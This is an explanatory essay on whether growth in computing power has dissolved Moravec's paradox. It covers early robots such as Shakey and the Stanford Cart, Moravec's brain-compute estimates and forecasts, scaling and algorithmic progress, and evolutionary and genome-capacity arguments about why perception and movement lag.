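# Has computing power dissolved Moravec's paradox?

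## What Moravec observed, and what closing the gap would mean

Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers could do tasks people find hard, such as checkers and algebra, before they could do tasks people find easy, such as recognising a cup and picking it up. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published it in 1988. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have used it ever since to explain why robots lag behind other software and to guess which jobs machines will take over next. Computers are now much faster, and programs can label photographs, hold conversations and write working code, but people still have to clear their own dinner tables. Whether computing power has dissolved the paradox depends partly on the evidence and partly on which of several claims people mean by it.

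### The remark and the robots behind it

In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) wrote that it is fairly easy to bring computers up to an adult's standard at checkers or on intelligence tests, but hard or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. By then programs had been solving adult puzzles for three decades. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recalled a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic that college students found hard. He also described a 1965 program by Daniel Bobrow that solved some high-school algebra word problems using a few hundred tricks, such as reading "is" as "equals".

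Around 1965 researchers began to connect cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. A camera picture reaches a computer as a grid of numbers, about a million of them for a good picture, and nothing in the grid marks where the cup ends and the table begins. The early programs therefore dealt only with bright blocks on a dark tabletop. Even so, Moravec (1984) reported in *Robots That Rove* that computers more powerful than the ones that had solved geometry and calculus problems could only sometimes locate a block and grab it. Shakey, a wheeled robot that the research institute SRI built around 1970, had a program called STRIPS that could plan how to push a ramp against a platform, drive up and knock a block off the top, but its vision program needed about an hour to find the block and the ramp.

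Moravec's own machine was the Stanford Cart, a television camera on wheels controlled remotely by a mainframe. It rolled one metre, stopped, took pictures, and stood still for ten to fifteen minutes while the mainframe computed the next metre. *Rover Visual Obstacle Avoidance* (Moravec, 1981) reports that a 20-metre obstacle course took about five hours. Moravec's doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), also records why runs failed. It describes two long indoor runs that went almost perfectly and an outdoor run in which the Cart drove into a cardboard polyhedron. Slowness was partly to blame, because shadows moved by up to half a metre between steps and the program used their edges as landmarks. Other faults had little to do with speed. The camera could not record sunlit white cardboard and deep shadow in the same picture, and one step of the program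 threw away correct measurements of obstacles that the Cart then hit. Even in the paradox's founding case, the failures came from poor sensors and faulty methods as well as too little computing power.

A few years after the book, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at the level of the world's top 100 players, but someone had to type in the moves. According to Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991), robotics at the time could offer only a complex and unreliable machine for finding and moving the pieces.

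Others came to similar conclusions. Minsky and Seymour Papert spent several years in the late 1960s on a robot that stacked children's blocks, and it took hundreds of small programs. One difficulty was getting the robot not to take its next block from the tower it was building. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". Rodney Brooks, another MIT roboticist, argued in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) that most of what people do all day is routine activity in a changing world and involves little problem-solving. He also noted that robots like Shakey and the Cart spent most of their computation on perception and on building an internal map, and little on planning. The psychologist Steven Pinker summarized the idea in *The Language Instinct* (1994): "the hard problems are easy and the easy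 problems are hard".

### Tasks, compute and models

In a formal task, symbols fully specify the possible states, the allowed moves and what counts as success. Chess, proof checking and sudoku are formal tasks. An embodied task, such as walking or turning a key in a stiff lock, requires sensing and moving in the physical world in real time. Ordinary jobs mix the two. For example, a cook who doubles a recipe does arithmetic and then cracks the eggs.

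Compute is the number of calculations a computer performs. Moravec measured speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, and recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that the machines available to AI researchers stayed near 1 MIPS from the 1950s until about 1990. Researchers today usually count compute in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. The Cart's mainframe ran at about 2.5 MIPS, according to *Stanford Cart*, a history on the website cyberneticzoo. The Cart took ten to fifteen minutes to travel each metre, so the mainframe executed 1.5 to 2.25 billion instructions per metre. To keep pace with a person walking one metre per second, the same program would have needed a computer 600 to 900 times faster.

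A person wrote the Cart's program by hand. Most current AI systems instead use a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights on examples to reduce the model's errors. The computing power used for training, which happens once, is called training compute, and the computing power used each time the finished model runs is called inference compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by an international group of experts, attributes a growing share of recent progress to inference compute, because models solve harder problems when they can compute for longer. A robot has less time to compute. A glass that slides off a table reaches the floor in about four tenths of a second, and a robot cannot catch it if its answer arrives later than that.

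Developers usually train models in stages. Pre-training exposes a model to a vast and varied body of text, pictures or sound, and takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on one kind of task, which builds on what the model has already learned. A model pre-trained on images and text together is called a vision-language model, and can answer questions about a photograph. If developers train it further to output robot movements, it becomes a vision-language-action model.

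A scaling curve shows how a model's measured error changes with its size or with the compute or data used to train it. Researchers can use such curves to put numbers on the claim that more computing power will fix a problem, by measuring how fast error falls as compute grows. They can then check whether error falls at a similar rate for folding towels and for labelling pictures.

### Order, resources and level

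People who disagree about whether the gap has closed often mean different things by "the gap". It can refer to the order in which machines acquired skills, the resources each skill requires, or how well machines perform today compared with people.

More computing power cannot change the order in which machines acquired these skills. Researchers had working chess programs by 1958, though Brooks noted that the four in existence had played six games between them. Image labelling, in which a program names the objects in a photograph, improved dramatically only around 2012. Most people still cannot have a machine fold their laundry at home. The order matters for the paradox only as a forecast that the next formal skill will arrive before the next embodied one.

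Perception has required much more computing power than chess. Around 1990, a desk-sized computer could play chess at grandmaster strength. Image labelling had to wait two more decades for graphics processors, chips that perform many calculations in parallel. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that researchers had largely established the underlying ideas in the 1980s. In 1991, Moravec roughly estimated that the average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess or proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. The last figure depends on an extrapolation from the human retina to the whole brain.

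Chess programs have long since surpassed every human player, and machines now label images well too. The level gap between those two skills has therefore closed, but their order has not changed and the resource gap may well remain. Laundry remains unsolved by all three measures. Robots fold shirts in demonstrations, but Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) observe in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a survey by 32 neuroscientists and engineers, that the most capable robot in a typical household is a vacuum cleaner that bumps into the furniture.

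Any of these comparisons also needs a measure of what is hard for people, and the feeling of effort is a poor one, for the reason Minsky gave. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), a study of the American labour market, instead uses how much performance varies between people. It varies widely on tasks that people regard as hard and very little on bodily ones. This variation can at least be measured, though it may be small for a task like walking partly because everyone practises it every day, while few people practise algebra.

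### Four abilities on the easy side

Moravec's sentence is about perception and mobility. By 1991 Moravec had added common-sense knowledge and "intuitive and visual problem solving". Pinker's list of what a four-year-old does without effort includes recognising a face, lifting a pencil, walking across a room and answering a question, so Pinker expected receptionists, as well as gardeners and cooks, to keep their jobs for decades. Later versions differ again, with *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) listing grasping, socialising and recognising emotions.

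These lists include at least four abilities: perception (telling what is there), spatial reasoning (working out where things are and how they would fit or move), language, and movement. They have advanced unevenly. Language has moved from the things machines do badly to the things they do well. Zador and colleagues now count writing publishable prose among machines' strengths and real-time physical control among their weaknesses. Spatial reasoning falls somewhere in between. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a German news outlet's summary of the international experts' findings from February 2026, mentions that general-purpose models that excel in complex contexts still fail at counting objects and reasoning about physical space.

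Even a single robot task can combine several of these abilities. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tests robot policies, the programs that turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. One task requires the robot to pick up an object by a particular part. When the researchers accepted any successful grasp instead, the success rate roughly doubled. They conclude that the policies can often grasp objects and that the failures come from reasoning. That is probably largely right, but a handle is a smaller target than a whole mug, so some of the failures may come from movement. To credit or blame compute for a robot's performance, we have to know which ability failed.

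### The best system for each task, or one model for all of them

Moravec compared two unrelated programs, one that played checkers and one that found blocks, with a single child. Following that example, one can ask how well the best machine does at each task separately. On this reading, the paradox had exceptions from the start, since robots were already doing embodied tasks such as welding and painting cars in the 1980s. Moravec had explained in 1984 why this worked. A fixed arm on an assembly line repeatedly meets nearly identical conditions, so methods that suit the frequent cases beat more demanding general ones. The dishwasher is a household example. It washes plates very well because engineers redesigned the job, but it cannot fetch a plate from the table.

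The alternative is to ask whether one general model, with one set of weights, can handle the proof, the photograph and the laundry. This standard is harder to meet, but more informative about the role of computing power. When a special-purpose machine succeeds, it is difficult to tell how much of the success came from its builders' knowledge of the task and how much from the compute they used. With a general model, researchers can keep the method fixed, vary the compute and see which skills improve.

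*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to distrust human ability as a yardstick for machines. It argues that people are specialists in whatever their ancestors needed to survive, and that Magnus Carlsen, long the world's top-ranked chess player, is good at chess only compared with other people. If so, a one-year-old sets a high standard for seeing and moving, while an adult sets a low one for checkers. A machine whose abilities were perfectly even could therefore still look uneven when compared with us.

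### Four explanations

According to the compute explanation, tasks differ only in how much compute they need, so growing compute will eventually be enough for all of them. Structural explanations attribute the difficulty of embodied tasks to something else, such as their reliance on evolved algorithms or the lack of data and good robot bodies. A third explanation, that the tasks were chosen in a biased way, casts doubt on the pattern itself.

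On the compute view, seeing and moving take vastly more calculation than logic or board games, and machines acquire each skill roughly when enough calculation becomes affordable. On the evolutionary view, hundreds of millions of years of natural selection gave animals highly efficient methods for seeing and moving that engineers have yet to match, while abstract reasoning is too recent for selection to have refined it much. On the data-and-bodies view, people have left an immense written record of their reasoning but hardly any record of touch, force and movement, and the hands, sensors and motors of present robots would limit even an excellent program. On the task-choice view, researchers mainly study problems that are hard for people or for machines but not for both, so the pattern they find comes from their own choice of problems.

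## The case that computing power made the difference

Moravec blamed the paradox on a shortage of computing power. He had made the argument by 1976, twelve years before *Mind Children*, in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, which the AI researcher Samuel Albanie retells in *Reflections on 2025* (2025). Octopuses, birds, whales and primates evolved intelligence more or less independently, so Moravec doubted that it depended on one rare design. He looked for a resource that all four had in quantity and settled on processing power. He estimated that the human optic nerve performed about ten billion edge-detecting operations per second, outperforming Stanford's computers by a factor of more than a million. Most AI researchers at the time were trying to capture knowledge and reasoning in symbols. Moravec wrote that "with enough power, anything will fly", and compared their approach to building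 aircraft with flapping wings.

His doctoral supervisor John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed. McCarthy believed that a 1960s mainframe running a million instructions per second would be fast enough for human-level intelligence once researchers had the right theory. In 1988 Moravec put the requirement at ten trillion, ten million times as many. Moravec told New York magazine in April 2026 that this dispute, more than anything else, had driven him to write for the public, according to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the interview.

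### From the retina to the whole brain

To compare brains with computers, Moravec needed a piece of nervous tissue whose job a program could also do. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it well, and robot-vision programs already did something similar. The retina turns an image into about a million signals, each of which reports an edge or a movement in one small patch. It does this roughly ten times per second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec reckoned that a vision program needs about 100 instructions to produce one such signal, and calculated as follows:

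- 1 million detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions per image
- 100 million instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, for the retina
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000, because the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina = 100 million MIPS for the brain

The last step is the least certain, because it assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic millimetre of retina. Moravec also gave the number of neurons in each, about 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would have given the brain 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his estimate. His 1988 figure of ten trillion operations per second, or 10 million MIPS, lies between the two. A tenfold error would move the forecast date by only five to seven years if computers double in speed for a given price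 every eighteen months to two years.

Moravec was estimating the speed that very efficient programs would need to reproduce the overall behaviour of groups of about a thousand neurons, so he was assuming that someone, or some learning process, would find those programs. He did not mean that a computer of this speed could simulate every neuron. His figure allows each neuron about 1,000 instructions per second, and a real neuron can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in that time.

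He checked the result against chess. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer running a chess program used about 16,000 instructions per position. Multiplying the two gives 3.2 trillion instructions per second, or about 3 million MIPS, roughly a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec considered it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to something as unnatural as chess, and concluded that the comparison supported the retina estimate.

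This is weak support, because nobody had measured what share of the brain a grandmaster uses for chess, and Moravec would probably have found a tenth or a hundredth plausible too. The check does count against very low estimates. If the whole brain were worth 1 million MIPS, Deep Blue would have needed three times the computing power of Kasparov's whole brain to narrowly beat him, which is possible only if its program was much less efficient than his thinking.

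Moravec's estimates nevertheless explain the paradox clearly. He rated a person's ability to carry out arbitrary calculations step by step at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction per second, which fits the millionfold advantage at arithmetic that he credited computers with in 1991. Yet a 1-MIPS computer had only a hundred-millionth of the power he estimated for the whole brain. Logic also took little computing power. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP settled a sixty-year-old conjecture in algebra after running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. A machine as powerful as Moravec's estimate of the brain would execute the same number of instructions, about 150 trillion, in a second and a half.

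### What each increase in speed allowed

Moravec had more direct evidence from thirty years of computer vision, where he could compare what programs did with the speed of the computers that ran them.

| Computer speed | What vision programs could do in real time, according to Moravec |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Follow a white line or spot on a mottled background |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex patches of grey, as guided bombs did |
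| 100 MIPS | Follow a road, as Carnegie Mellon's self-driving Navlab vehicle did |
| 1,000 MIPS | Build a rough three-dimensional picture of the surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The last two rows were projections. Programs could already find objects in a cluttered bin, but they took about an hour at 10 MIPS. A 10,000-MIPS computer would execute those 36 billion instructions in about four seconds. By the same measure, a 100-MIPS robot such as Navlab had about the mental power of a housefly.

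Faster computers also changed how people wrote programs. Moravec noted that at 1 MIPS, the best results came from efficient code that experts had tuned by hand. At around 100 MIPS, a program could compare its input with many hypotheses, and it had so many adjustable settings that a learning procedure set them better than a programmer could. In the late 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text used hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples. Speech recognition followed a similar course. In 1992, after learning from hundreds of hours of recordings, a Carnegie Mellon program called Sphinx II recognised several thousand words from any English speaker. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with an extra 100 MIPS of special circuitry.

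Sphinx II also shows why the table is weaker evidence than it seems. The Carnegie Mellon group had more computing power than its predecessors, but it also had volunteers who recorded those hundreds of hours of speech. Better methods, larger collections of examples and faster machines arrived together, so a record of what programs could do at each speed doesn't show how much the faster machines contributed.

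### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec argued that AI researchers had not had the benefit of faster computers. This was his answer to the obvious objection in the 1990s that robots had barely improved since the 1950s, even though computers had become enormously faster. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS.

From the 1950s until 1990, AI programs ran on about 1 MIPS or less, which Moravec attributed partly to money. In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers, such as the IBM 704, which ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS. Early results disappointed the funders, and in the 1960s laboratories made do with medium-sized machines costing a few million dollars. Support fell again after the Vietnam War, and for most of the 1970s researchers shared PDP-10 computers that delivered just under 1 MIPS. In the 1980s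 many groups bought Vax computers for $100,000 each, and then individual researchers got Sun-3 workstations for $10,000, but both ran at about 1 MIPS. The field used the savings to give more people a computer rather than to buy faster ones. Moravec also blamed habit and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough. After 1990, when 1 MIPS cost $1,000 and nobody needed to buy anything slower, the power available to a single program rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

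Chess was the main exception. It attracted publicity, so IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel at various times lent or built large machines for it. IBM's first complete chess program ran on an IBM 704 in 1958 and played terribly. Over the next forty years, chess programs gained a few good ideas and better libraries of openings and endings, and became able to examine ten million times as many move sequences. Moravec thought the increase in move sequences mattered most.

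If the history is right, it offers something like a natural experiment, in which chess got the computing power and advanced while the other problems did not get it. But chess also differs from robot vision in being a formal task, so a program can generate every legal move and determine with certainty when it has won. A fairer comparison would be a perception problem with access to equally large machines. Moravec named two, the analysis of spy-satellite images and the search for oil from seismic recordings, and reported that both were doing well. Organisations in both fields kept their results secret, so outsiders could not check his claim.

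### A flood over a landscape

Moravec summed up his view in an image that people still reproduce. He pictured human abilities as a landscape, with height standing for how good people are at each one. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are lowlands, theorem proving and chess are foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are mountain peaks. Growing computer performance is a flood that slowly covers the land. In 1998 Moravec wrote that the water had drowned the lowlands half a century earlier, had since reached the foothills, and would cover the peaks within another half-century, by about 2048.

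Moravec agreed that evolution had shaped the terrain, since the peaks are skills that long mattered for survival, but he disagreed with proponents of evolutionary explanations about what follows. In his picture, the water rises everywhere at the same rate because a computer is a universal machine that can run any program. Higher peaks take longer to reach, but they don't require a different kind of machine.

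That universality guarantees only that a fast enough computer can run a program for folding laundry if such a program exists. Speed alone does not produce the program, and much of the later argument over computing power concerns where the programs come from.

### Sutton, Gwern and Albanie

Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial, error and reward. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that over seventy years of AI research, methods that make good use of growing computation have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. In speech recognition, for example, statistical programs that did more calculation outperformed 1970s programs that drew on linguists' knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computers do. Albanie concludes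 that researchers should resist building in what they know, and should instead build systems that can discover strategies for themselves and give those systems more compute.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, made a more specific claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 after OpenAI introduced its language model GPT-3. Neural networks are models made of many simple connected units, loosely inspired by neurons. Gwern argued that once researchers have a network design that keeps working as it grows, they can train ever larger networks on ever more data, and increasingly sophisticated abilities will emerge without anybody designing them one by one. Huxiu reports that Gwern had earlier thought Moravec's reasoning had an air of numerology. Unlike Moravec's argument, the scaling hypothesis requires data as well as compute, and for language the internet had already supplied the data.

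Albanie calls this position "the Compute Theory of Everything". He came to accept it in early 2021, when a simple system beat the specialised computer vision networks he had spent months designing at Oxford. The simple system won because its developers had used vastly more compute for pre-training. By the end of 2025, he was watching senior engineers come to the same view as models began to fix their code. His experience is good evidence about recognising images and writing software, but none of his examples involves a machine that handles objects, so it cannot settle whether the theory applies to everything.

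### How the forecasts turned out

Moravec's forecasts were specific enough to check, and he did best on hardware. In 1998 he wrote that the supercomputers of a decade later would be more than powerful enough to match the brain. In 2008 the supercomputer Roadrunner, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, passed a thousand trillion operations per second, ten times his estimate for the brain. Moravec also expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS (100 trillion instructions per second) before 2030. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022 for about $1,600, has a peak speed of roughly 80 trillion operations per second. Counting one operation as one instruction, that is 80 million MIPS, eight times his 1988 target of 10 million. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls the 1988 forecast "remarkably accurate".

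A graphics card reaches its peak speed only on work that it can divide into thousands of identical calculations. Neural networks suit this, but many other programs do not. Moravec also held that a machine working at human pace needs about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, and from the number of connections in the brain he put its memory at 100 million megabytes. By his estimates, home computers now match the brain's speed, but the RTX 4090 has only about 24,000 megabytes of memory, some four thousand times less than the brain.

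His forecasts about robots did worse. In *Superhumanism*, an interview for Wired, Platt (1995) reported that Moravec expected universal robots capable of complex work by 2010 and robots of human-level intelligence by 2040. The first date passed long ago. According to Huxiu, Moravec told New York magazine that his household's latest robot vacuum cleaner was the first to do what he had hoped for in the 1980s. The 2040 date is still open, and it allowed a decade or more between the arrival of the hardware and the arrival of the robots, so the failure of present robots to match people is consistent with that forecast.

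Conversation came sooner than Moravec's picture implied. He had put social interaction on the peaks beside hand-eye coordination, and wrote that machines would be able to talk intelligently with any human on any subject once the water had covered the highest peaks. Chatbots now discuss almost any subject, while robots still struggle to handle dishes. In his 2000 essay *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec also doubted that reasoning programs would acquire verbal common sense. He may have been right about the reasoning programs of that period, which worked from rules that people wrote by hand, but he did not expect another kind of program to learn common sense from text, without a body.

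A defender of the compute explanation could answer that Moravec overestimated the computing power that conversation needs. A rough calculation supports this. A language model with 100 billion weights performs about two operations per weight for each word or word fragment it produces. At ten fragments per second, which is faster than people talk, it needs 2 trillion operations per second, or about 2 million MIPS. That is a fiftieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and slightly less than Deep Blue used for chess. But if researchers estimate the compute a skill needs only after machines acquire it, they can make the theory fit any order of events. To test the theory, they would have to make the estimate beforehand.

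Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but training one turned out to take far more. He partly anticipated this in 1998, when he predicted that manufacturers would train programs on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times more powerful than anything that would fit in a robot, then copy the results into large numbers of robots with modest processors. Developers of language models now work in much this way.

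In the April 2026 interview, Moravec, by then 77 and retired, thought AI was broadly following the course he had predicted and would not take much longer. Huxiu reports that he had wrongly expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people design for particular abilities, with code that permits or forbids certain behaviour. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, developed them in the 1980s on the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon, but Moravec did not take them seriously. He thought their inventors were copying a structure they did not understand, like islanders who build a bamboo control tower and expect aircraft to land. ChatGPT's sudden success at imitating human conversation astonished him. He had been right that intelligence needed enormous computing power, but had expected the wrong kind of program to use it. He attributed his foresight partly to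 luck.

### Powerful chips, clumsy robots

The main objection to the compute explanation is that supercomputers were well past Moravec's threshold by 2008 and gaming computers had roughly reached it by 2022, yet neither advance produced a robot with human dexterity. If a lack of computing power were all that held robots back, a laboratory could connect a good robot arm to a large computer and have it tidy a kitchen.

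Moravec's defenders can fairly say that his figure was a minimum. He assumed highly efficient programs and warned that a general-purpose machine may use ten or more times the resources of one built for a single task. Ten times his figure is a billion MIPS, which is more than an RTX 4090 can deliver but well within the capacity of a modern data centre. Robots are still clumsy despite such data centres, so his defenders have to argue from training compute instead or concede that the programs are missing.

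Recent evidence from language models makes it harder to argue that only compute matters. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that recent growth in model capabilities has come mostly from better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same number of calculations. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outsiders had usually overestimated how many it used.

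backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which follows pre-training. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied there that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. Even 10^26 is a huge number, and a machine running at Moravec's brain speed would take over 30,000 years to perform that many operations. But if Kaplan is right, Moravec's rule that AI improves at the pace of the available hardware no longer describes the field, because models have been improving faster than that. A staff member at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, holds a similar view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the staff member as attributing a very large part of the acceleration in AI research to gains in compute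 efficiency.

Algorithmic progress weakens the compute explanation, which ranks tasks by the compute they need as if that amount were fixed. If better methods can reduce the compute needed to write an essay by a large factor within a few years, then the amount a task needs depends on the methods people have found for it so far. Robotics might therefore lag because engineers have yet to find good methods for moving and handling things.

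Supporters of the compute explanation reply that researchers need compute to find better methods. Developers test a new idea by training models with and without it and comparing their errors. They usually start with small models, which take less compute, and then repeat the most promising experiments with larger ones, because some ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one. A laboratory with more chips can test more ideas at a more realistic size. Kaplan, despite his emphasis on algorithms, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists how a company allocates its compute as one of three things the public should track, alongside how much of the research AI itself performs and how well people oversee its agents. Moravec's example of the text readers also supports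 this view, since programs that learned typefaces from examples appeared only once computers were fast enough to run the learning.

The reply is persuasive for language, where experiments run entirely on chips. Researchers can train two models on the same text and compare their errors, and twice as many chips allow roughly twice as many experiments. But an engineer with a new method for grasping mugs has to watch a robot try it, and each attempt takes several seconds however fast the computer is. More robots or a good simulator would help, but a simulator has to get friction and soft materials right before its results carry over to a real hand. Computing power can therefore speed up the search for algorithms much more in language than in handling objects, so robots would lag behind even if enough compute could eventually find every method they need.

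## The case that evolution gave perception and movement better algorithms

Moravec also used evolution to explain the paradox. In *Mind Children* he wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the human brain hold "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world", whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and people have yet to master it. On this account, algebra seems hard because people are bad at it, not because it is especially difficult. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec compared a clerk with a gatherer. A gatherer can drop a berry without much harm, but a clerk who misses one digit can spoil a whole calculation, and the alertness to sights and noises that kept the gatherer alive only distracts the clerk.

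Moravec concluded that evolutionarily old skills, such as perception and movement, need more computing than newer ones. If natural selection instead found better algorithms for the old skills, a computer as fast as the brain would still perform them worse until engineers found equally good algorithms.

### What is left after compute and data

Ege Erdil makes the fullest argument for better algorithms in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications* (2024), a newsletter issue from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. Erdil thinks the evolutionary age of a skill cannot explain the paradox on its own, because animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do.

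He treats the brain as a neural network with about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion (10^14) connections between them, or synapses. He counts each firing of a synapse as roughly one arithmetic operation, and a synapse fires between one and a hundred times per second:

- 10^14 synapses × 1 to 100 firings per second = 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP per second
- 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds (about thirty years) = 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP

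The lowest speed in this range equals Moravec's 100 million MIPS, which he calculated by a different method. The total on the last line is, in effect, the training compute of a thirty-year-old. Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the company Mechanize with Erdil, estimated it at about 10^24 in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and said that the largest AI training runs had recently passed it. A Claude model that used a tenth of Kaplan's 10^26 ceiling would match the top of Erdil's range.

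Machines also learn from more examples than children do. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador mentions a program trained on more than ten million labelled examples to answer questions about pictures. A child who asked one question per second, without sleeping, would need almost four months to collect as many.

Erdil attributes differences in performance between systems to compute, data and algorithms, so if a machine has at least as much compute and data as a person and still does worse, the person must have the better algorithm. He doesn't think all the brain's algorithms are better, since many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately. He also suggests that the brain gets some of its advantage by using only a small part of itself at a time. A conventional network uses all its connections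 on every fragment of text, which takes about six operations per connection during training. A network with 10^14 connections could therefore process fewer than two billion fragments in 10^24 operations, whereas language models train on trillions.

The weakness of this reasoning is that it compares totals. A language model uses its 10^25 operations mostly on text, and recordings of robots handling things are far scarcer than text. Erdil's figures therefore show that people have a better method for learning language, which a child learns from a tiny fraction of the words a model needs. They don't show the same for picking up a mug, because no machine has practiced that as much as a person has. The estimate of the brain's compute could also be too low. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that neurons may do more computing than people think.

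### What fits in a genome

Whatever evolution passes on biologically has to fit into the genome, which in humans has about 3 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four possibilities, or two bits, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, which *Lost in translation* compares to the contents of an old compact disc. Erdil uses a lower figure of 400 megabytes. A network with 10^14 connections, at one byte each, takes up 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times Erdil's figure. Zador calculates that picking out one neuron among 10^11 takes 37 bits, so just to list where 10^14 synapses lead would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times the genome's capacity. Only very simple animals have genomes with room to specify every connection, such as the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses.

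Erdil infers that evolution cannot have set the strengths of the connections in a human brain the way training sets a model's weights. He thinks evolution could have shaped only the brain's general layout, its learning procedure and some basic instincts, and that people learn the rest within their lifetimes.

Zador starts from almost the same arithmetic and concludes that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt walks within hours and spiders hatch ready to hunt, so they have little time to learn. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by a mother of the other species still dig like their biological parents. A genome cannot list all of a brain's connections, but it can hold rules for making them. A short rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size.

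In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues from Zador's laboratory tested how much skill such a compressed recipe can encode. They trained a neural network with about 600,000 weights to read handwritten digits. A second network, with about 2,000 weights, stood in for the genome. It took the labels of any two neurons in the large network and calculated how strongly they should connect. The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, fitted the small one to the result, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle. The rebuilt network read 94% of new digits correctly with no further training, compared with 10% for a network with random weights and 98% for a fully trained one.

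So a recipe 322 times smaller than a network can contain a working skill, though the human genome would need a compression ratio of several hundred thousand. In a harder test with colour photographs, the rebuilt networks started ahead but then learned no faster than ordinary ones. A network that started with the digit recipe learned to sort pictures of clothes slightly more slowly than one that started from scratch. But recipes for the early layers of the photograph network helped a new network learn to read house numbers, so some of what they contain carries over to related tasks.

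The disagreement between Erdil and Zador matters for Moravec's paradox. If evolution mainly improved a general learning procedure, people should have an edge in algebra as well as in walking, and that edge cannot explain why machines learned algebra first. Sutskever thinks evolution probably gave people a great deal of built-in help with vision, hearing and locomotion. But people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and since neither existed until recently, he suspects that people have better methods of learning. Models have still overtaken the average person in both subjects by learning from far more examples.

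Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has a theory of how a small genome could favour particular skills. Adam Marblestone, formerly a neuroscience researcher at Google DeepMind, explains it in Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex and starts out nearly blank, and a steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which changes little after birth. The steering part produces the rewards that determine what the learning part learns, so a young squirrel attends to acorns and a human baby attends to faces. Patel notes in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that a reward function can be a single line of code, so a genome could hold a thousand of them.

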